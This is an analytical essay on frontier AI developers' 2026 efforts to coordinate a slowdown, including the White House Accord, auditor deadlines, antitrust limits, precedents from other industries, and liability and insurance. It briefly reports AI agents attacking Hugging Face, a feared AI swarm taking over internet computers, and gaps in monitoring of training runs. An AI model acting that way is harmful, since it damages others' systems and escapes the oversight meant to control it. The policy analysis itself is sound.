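Between June and December 2026, the leading American developers publicly tried to change the rules of the collective-action problem they were caught in. The attempt began with proposals to slow down, and by December it had produced a set of dates for hiring auditors. The promises became much more definite over time, but the later promises that the companies share don't limit the speed of development.

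### Asking for a brake

Anthropic published a post in June on a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development. In a separate essay that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A coordinated slowdown affects every company before anyone knows which model will turn out to be dangerous, whereas a power to block stops only the company that has already built a dangerous model.

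Neither proposal bound Anthropic to anything. In February the company had given up its promise to pause alone, on the grounds that less careful rivals would then set the pace of development. Proposing that everyone slow down together follows from that argument, but a company that suggests a joint pause also loses nothing if the others decline.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down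 together.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development without saying when anyone should use it. People who wanted an immediate slowdown could sign, as could people who wanted only the option in an emergency, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many favoured slowing down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helps create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a public list of signatories that includes a rival's chief scientist can give developers some of the trust they need to hold back, though it wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

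The signatures carry some weight because chief scientists know how fast their own systems are improving, and many of the signatories probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But the signatories were volunteers, so their number is weak evidence of what most staff think. They could not commit their employers, and they did not promise to slow their own work.

### The September essay

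Amodei set out a fuller plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He became convinced that the time had come because AI had become good enough at building AI to speed up progress drastically since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He accepts that the attack did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of harm. He believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent them on safety research.

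His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking offers a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
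3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to the first step, embedding evaluators, which is the only step a company can take alone. Embedded evaluators make a later promise about speed easier to believe, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. This commitment is also easier to check than most, because an evaluator who loses access can tell the public unless a contract forbids it. If Anthropic shut the evaluators out, it would lose credibility but face no penalty.

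If only Anthropic admits outside evaluators, they can help convince OpenAI that Anthropic isn't racing in secret, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. OpenAI might then be confident enough to hold back while Anthropic remains too unsure to do the same. Amodei therefore wants governments to require every frontier company to give evaluators the same access.

Within a day, heads of rival companies had endorsed the call for pacing. Their support mattered more than their staff's because chief executives decide what a company spends and when it releases a model. But endorsing a principle doesn't set a measurable speed, so an executive could later decide that pacing means something milder without clearly breaking his word.

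OpenAI's decision to delay selling shares to the public looks more expensive. Sam Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company without public shareholders has fewer people demanding quick growth. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of money, and the new investors will also expect a return.

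### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control.

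Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company should also make sure its models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Both report to a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

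The text includes the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A company could follow that principle and every other term of the Accord while training its next model as fast as its chips allow. Gan's model therefore predicts that the audits could make the race less dangerous without slowing it.

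Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Companies therefore have hardly any legal reason to comply, though one that ignored the Accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Lying about compliance would be riskier, because a company that falsely told investors that an auditor had approved its controls could face a claim for deception under securities law.

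It is also hard for outsiders to check. The auditors report to a company's own directors, so rivals may never learn of a breach they would otherwise respond to.

The people involved disagreed about whether the Accord was a first step. Amodei called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same word. In Basu's account, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more like a finished job. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies and not regulate them. The disagreement affects the incentive to comply, because companies have more reason to protect their reputation for keeping this agreement if they expect to negotiate others.

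Outside reactions also varied. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race will reduce the harm to Americans.

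The commercial pressures were plain on the day of the signing, when OpenAI launched a range of products, including a new personal assistant. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face attack. This makes it more likely than OpenAI's own account suggested that haste contributed to the attack, although the executives may have had reasons other than competition to hurry.

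A common rule has to bind every competitor, and the Accord falls far short of that. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Nvidia signed, but it sells chips to the others and earns more when they race.

### From principles to dates

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. In November, Amodei published a second essay outlining legislation based on five principles. Amodei also reports that Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards following that framework, and that embedded evaluators have started work at the company.

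He hopes to formalise these steps over time, which suggests that Anthropic can still withdraw them. If it did, its rivals would have no claim against it. It would mostly lose influence, because a company looks foolish asking Congress to bind everyone to rules it has just abandoned. A public campaign can therefore serve as a weak commitment device. Acting early may also help show that the proposed rules are workable, since a rival would find it harder to call embedded evaluators impractical once another developer had them.

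On 3 December the six signatories of the Accord agreed to their first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The last column of the table covers how someone outside the company could check each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only from the company's own account |
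| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | If the company or the auditor names the other |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | From the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

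These promises remain voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined anything. Each company may also set its own minimum because the standards are internal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee did not meet by then could still say it had kept its word.

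Dates are still an improvement, because others can see whether a company meets them. On 1 January it will be clear which of the six companies have an auditor. Rivals who don't trust each other can learn something from small promises like this before they risk a larger one, although keeping an easy promise is only weak evidence that a company would keep one that demands more of it.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

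Competition law normally treats a race between companies as a good thing. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or cut output, whatever the rivals' reasons. They might treat an agreement to improve products more slowly the same way, or they might weigh its benefits against its harms.

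Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it sounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

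The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. They may lobby together for a law, because a 1961 Supreme Court decision protects joint appeals to the government. They can usually share safety research and develop common tests, provided they don't use these to fix prices or shut out a competitor. Any company can slow down on its own. The riskiest agreements would cover how fast capabilities may improve, when models may be released, or how much computing power goes into research. Amodei's second step requires at least one of these agreements.

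Conditional promises, such as a promise to slow down for as long as a rival does, can also cause legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, has treated some such public offers as invitations to collude. In 2006 it took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to offer its only rival an end to their price war. A pledge about safety might fare better than one about prices, but a company's lawyers would probably still be nervous about a public offer to pause if Google did.

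Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will require government support. Altman thought the companies could start without an antitrust exemption. Both can be right, since the companies could bring in evaluators, share incident reports and set their own pace under current law, and would need help only to agree on a common pace. Under Altman's position, a company that would prefer not to slow down cannot blame antitrust law for the delay.

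Government support could take several forms. A statute that set the limit would solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The Justice Department can also review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to sue, but private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies.

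The president's signature on the Accord probably doesn't provide such protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had argued that federal officials knew of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and tacitly approved it. The Court held that such approval would give them no immunity. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, took part in the December meeting as a vice-chair of the task force, but his presence wouldn't change that rule. The Accord's audits are unlikely to break the law, because they don't restrict competition. A speed limit that the companies agreed on at one of their regular meetings would be much more open to legal challenge.

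An unlawful pact would also make a poor commitment device. Courts don't enforce illegal agreements, so the companies that kept to it could not sue one that cheated.

Critics see pacing as protection for the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. He writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A supporter can take this to mean that nobody falls behind by being careful, as under any common rule, but to a critic it sounds like a promise that the leaders will keep their lead.

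Which of them is right depends partly on how the limit works. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a newcomer scores 60. If no company may improve by more than 20 percent a year, after two years they can reach at most 144 and about 86, and the gap will have grown from 40 to about 58. A common ceiling of 120 in the first year and 144 in the second would hold back the leader just as much but let the newcomer catch up. It would still protect the leader from a newcomer whose new idea could have taken it past 144. Under either rule, customers would wait longer for better products.

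Rivals who agree on a pace may also slow work that should continue. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. An agreement on AI would need to limit capabilities while leaving companies free to compete on safety.

### What had changed by December

AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis titled its November report on that model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

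Spending also rose. Figures Fortune published in October put the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported that month that, by Bloomberg's count, those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The Accord doesn't limit spending, so none of this breaks it, but the spending could make a later slowdown harder to sustain, because companies would still have to pay for unused chips and would be more tempted to use them in a sudden sprint.

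Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of progress. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. In November, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from those data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up. It is poor evidence about whether companies have kept their promises, because the acceleration began months before any of these promises and the data come from one company.

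Outside scrutiny has had some effect. Besides the evaluators at Anthropic, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR reported in October that when the testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a later stage of training. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This change made development safer but did not necessarily slow it.

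International coordination, the third of Amodei's steps, has barely begun. He welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Acknowledging this collective-action problem is easier than getting anyone to slow down.

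The November releases alone don't show that the companies were insincere. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". A model released in November had probably been in development since before his September essay. The companies' pace should also be compared with how fast they would otherwise have gone. If automated research would have tripled the speed of progress and the companies only let it double, they would have given up a third of their possible speed, but progress would still have accelerated.

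Releases can also understate how fast a developer is moving. Amodei worries most about systems that help build their successors, and a company can use these internally before releasing them to customers. A developer that stopped releasing models and used the spare computing power for research would appear to be slowing down while its research sped up.

None of the public measures shows a slowdown, though, which counts against the attempt for anyone who expected one by December. Better evidence would be the share of computing power each company devotes to making models more capable, how long it waits between training a model and using it internally, and whether it has ever held a model back because an evaluator objected. Evaluators with an employee's access could learn all of this, but rivals and the public will learn it only if the companies let the evaluators publish it.

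## What collective safety rules achieved in other industries

The White House Accord commits its signatories to safety controls but sets no penalty for neglecting them. The American chemical industry adopted a code of that kind in 1989, and economists have since measured its effects. Nuclear power stations, banks and refrigerant makers came under stricter arrangements, most of which worked better.

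### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public held it against chemical companies in general. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and graded its own progress. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

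King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for fixed differences between companies, so it is better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report progress that the code had not caused.

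Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a worse effect in data through 2001. To separate the effect of membership from existing differences between members and non-members, they used factors that predict membership but should not otherwise affect pollution, such as whether a company belonged to the association before the code existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, enough to cancel more than three years of the average plant's reductions.

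The results for accidents were better than those for emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants by one method and 0.66 by another. Both methods show a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Accidents and emissions likely differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. The code helped companies learn to prevent accidents, which was already in their financial interest, but did little about the harm their emissions caused others.

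The association required outside certification from 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. They did not examine pollution, where there were more problems for outside checks to correct.

Responsible Care did protect share prices. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how 92 chemical accidents affected the shares of other companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the adoption of Responsible Care it cost them 1.1 percent, and afterwards almost nothing. Non-members gained as much as members, so they could free ride. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours and openness about hazards reassured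 people. The companies had united to save a shared reputation, which they could do without cutting pollution. AI developers who mainly fear for their industry's reputation could likewise protect it without making their systems safer.

### Why nuclear plants inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear industry had founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained that an event at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all reactors. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires the owners of every reactor to help pay for a major accident at any one of them. For this reason, the nuclear commentator Devanney calls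 the plants each other's effective insurers.

Firms in the AI race models also suffer from each other's carelessness, but they can respond only by speeding up or slowing down. Nuclear utilities could also send inspectors to each other's plants, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, describes the procedure. Every two years, a team of about 20, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5, and its president read out all the grades to the heads of the 26 utilities in a closed room. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Poor grades also raised a plant's insurance premiums, and INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission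 (NRC), which could close the plant.

The penalties were heavier for more serious offences. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including operators asleep on the job. When letters and further inspections did not fix the problems, the NRC shut the plant in 1987. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

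Between the 1980s and 2011, emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell sharply, as did workers' exposure to radiation. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every plant belonged to it, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC grew stricter over the same years. King and Lenox quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, on the importance of the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning the NRC.

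The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, had been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years when serious corrosion was found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had suspected corrosion there in 2001 and drafted an order to close the plant. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. A few months later, workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel of the reactor vessel.

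### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, and regulators let them recover their costs through electricity prices. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious violations became, if anything, less common at the sold reactors, even though these reactors ran more of the time.

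Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method and found a much smaller improvement. That improvement is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out 2008 and 2009. The safest reading is that exposure to profit did no visible damage, contrary to what the critics expected.

Hausman thinks the profit motive itself protected safety. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so each day of shutdown costs the owner a lot of income. This incentive protects safety only if a regulator will close an unsafe plant. She adds that the data cover minor events and not the risk of a catastrophe, for which owners' liability is limited. She also says that an owner about to close a plant for good might skimp on repairs.

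This is some evidence against the idea that competition always erodes safety, though the competition was mild. When a reactor stops for repairs, its owner loses a few weeks of sales but rivals don't gain a lasting lead, so there was hardly any contest effect. An AI company would have the same incentive as the reactor owners if a serious failure reliably took its model off the market, but it would also have to weigh what a rival might gain in the meantime.

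### Savings banks that lost their examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies. The best evidence from banking comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings banks in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas for political reasons. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision department left. Two field agents remained for almost 500 institutions.

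*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) shows that savings banks made riskier loans, grew faster and failed more often after their region lost examiners, although the written rules were the same as in the rest of the country. An earlier version of the study reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once the government had brought in examiners from elsewhere, about two years later. Similar institutions with a different supervisor did not show this pattern. Because the examiners left for reasons unconnected with the banks' conduct, this is unusually good evidence that someone needs to check whether rules are being followed.

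Those examiners only visited banks. The largest American banks have resident examiners, and the evidence on them is more mixed. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the fact that the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the examiners' time than similar banks elsewhere. Banks that got more attention had safer loans, with no loss of growth or profit. But in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives while some 65 government examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the losing portfolio out of reports it routinely gave the examiners.

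Monitoring may also change what people report more than what they do. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules better but did not make them take more care.

### Cows and refrigerants

Ostrom's field cases include Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers have shared summer pastures for more than five centuries. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check compliance by counting the cows and the hay. The official who fined offenders kept half of the money, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

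Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features that long-lasting systems for managing shared resources tend to have in common. They define clearly who may use the resource, their rules suit local conditions, and users can help change those rules. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences, and disputes are cheap to settle. The government respects the users' right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller ones.

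Common rules can also work between countries, as they did in protecting the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, which they later banned. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives. Every country in the United Nations has joined. United Nations scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

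Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell the replacements. A ban therefore cost DuPont much less than it would have if the company had nothing else to sell. Scientists could also detect cheating, though slowly. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

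### How AI compares

AI most resembles these cases in the number of parties. INPO could gather the heads of 26 utilities in one room, and there are fewer leading American AI developers than that. Unlike American utilities, however, AI companies can lose customers to competitors in China. The Montreal Protocol dealt with countries outside the agreement by restricting trade with them. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerant or advanced chips far more easily than a finished AI model, which crosses a border as a file.

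Chips are AI's closest equivalent to Törbel's cows, since data centres are large and hard to hide. But counting chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a new model. To learn that, inspectors need to see a developer's most valuable secrets. American reactors used a few well-known designs, so a utility revealed little by letting a competitor's engineer inspect its plant. In the oil industry, where methods differ more, the government regulator warned the oil spill commission that companies might resist such inspections. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers inspect its work, so AI inspectors will mostly have to come from outside the competing firms. INPO matches industry salaries to hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which would be expensive in AI.

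The speed of AI development makes this harder. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. More than two years passed between the first warnings about Peach Bottom and the shutdown, and an AI developer can replace its models several times in that period. A visit every two years could still judge how a company handles warnings and whether its staff can stop a test, because habits change more slowly than models.

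Penalties that grow with the offence work only if the offender will still be around and vulnerable when the next penalty arrives. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race. If so, a company that cheats this year will need customers, insurers and permits next year, so a modest penalty can deter it. But later penalties would not deter a company that could win a decisive and permanent lead.

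Governments could supply an outside authority sooner than they could change any of this. Where they have not supplied one, the results have been poor. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ran a voluntary programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks. It closed the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns had collapsed, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill blames differences in safety culture and regulation. In the United States the industry's lobbying group also wrote many of the safety standards, which one insider described as the "lowest common denominator". The standards that the Accord's signatories develop together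 could easily be just as weak.

AI companies can remove some dangerous features from their models with little loss of business, but slowing their research is a greater commercial risk. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons serves nearly every customer as well as one that doesn't, so a rule requiring such refusals resembles the ban on CFCs, for which manufacturers had affordable substitutes. A company that slows its research can keep selling its current models only until a competitor offers a better one.

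### Industries that survived their accidents

Successful rules are easier to find than failed ones. Researchers can study INPO because the nuclear industry survived Three Mile Island, but an agreement that collapsed in its first year may have left no records. Ostrom studied both successes and failures, but the cases people recommend to AI companies are mostly successes.

In most of these cases the rules also came after the damage. Barnett and King note that Maine's lobster fishers began to regulate themselves after a collapse in the catch had closed important canneries. The chemical code followed Bhopal, and INPO followed a meltdown. The American navy had lost a submarine outside combat about every three years before the *Thresher* sank with 129 people in 1963. It then set up a strict certification system, and by 2011 it had not lost any certified submarines. Each disaster was severe enough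 to overcome resistance to new rules but still left people able to act on it.

No AI accident has yet come near the scale that developers say they fear, so companies and governments would have to agree on strict rules based on forecasts and near misses. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed before most of the expected harm to health had occurred. But they had already known for two years about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the ozone layer could recover.

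## Liability, insurance and taxes

Liability, compulsory insurance and taxes make a dangerous practice more expensive but, unlike an outright ban such as the one on CFCs, let each company decide whether to continue. This suits AI in one respect, because a developer usually knows better than a regulator which precautions would help and what they would cost. But someone still has to estimate the cost of the harm, and the company has to be able to pay it.

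### When damages lead to enough care

A company that must compensate everyone it harms will spend on precautions until another dollar would reduce the damages it expects to pay by less than a dollar. This is also the best level of care for society if the company's expected damages equal the expected harm. For the two to be equal, courts must hold the company liable whenever it causes harm and value the harm correctly, and the company must have enough money to pay.

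Suppose a developer's product has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. A $50 million precaution would remove the risk. If the developer is worth only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million and it refuses the precaution. It would have to be worth at least $5 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't cover the damages it might owe.

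*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell legal help from AI and whose possible liabilities far exceed their assets. Frontier developers are much richer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether they could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while several start-ups might go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic have become far more valuable since then, but a higher valuation doesn't mean they have the cash to pay, and investors may leave after a disaster, when the company needs them.

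A catastrophe of the kind in the race models would leave even the richest company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. In the three-firm example, a catastrophe destroys everything the firms own, so a law that made each firm pay for everyone else's losses would not change the firms' choices. A charge can affect those choices only if it comes before the catastrophe.

### What courts can reach

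In most American cases, a victim must prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that the victim would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count not building the system as such a step. A developer can therefore cause harm without being negligent if nobody knows how to make its model safe.

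Weil would apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. The victim can expect compensation even if the tiger's owner took precautions.

Strict liability still requires proof of causation. Many AI harms should be traceable to one system, as the Hugging Face attack was, but *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives examples that are not. One is AI-generated misinformation in an election. Another arises when a developer publishes details of its model, which helps slower labs catch up and so makes the leaders hurry. If victims can prove their case only a quarter of the time, a company expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm.

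Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt every company responsible. Weil proposes charging for such risks in advance by adding punitive damages to compensation in smaller cases. Suppose a careless practice has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. To recover that through the small accidents alone, courts would have to add $2 billion to the damages for each one.

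That figure depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $200 million. An award of $2 billion would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. American law also reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that hasn't happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A statute could also set the rule before the first accident, which matters if AI advances too quickly for early cases to get through the courts.

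A company might respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore make the award depend on how much the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. He concedes that the scheme would do little about dangers that give no warning.

Liability would also leave the reward for winning the race unchanged. Weil, who wants AI governance to centre on liability, acknowledges that a winner-take-all race may distort companies' choices in ways that liability doesn't fully capture. In Gan's main scenario, labs would keep racing even if they took full account of one another's losses.

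### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make a developer pay for a risk before any harm occurs. In the limited-assets example, an insurer that could pay the full $10 billion would charge about $100 million if the developer skipped the precaution and very little if it didn't, so an insured developer would spend the $50 million on the precaution. But the developer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. The government would have to make insurance compulsory.

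Insurance can also make companies careless because they no longer bear the whole loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research. He argues that an insurer reduces risk if it can see how careful its customers are and finds prevention cheaper than paying claims, and that otherwise it mostly spreads the losses.

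Insurers try hardest to prevent harm when they could lose a lot on one customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, reduced harm. Specialist insurers also do better at prevention than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Competition can weaken prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a cheaper policy.

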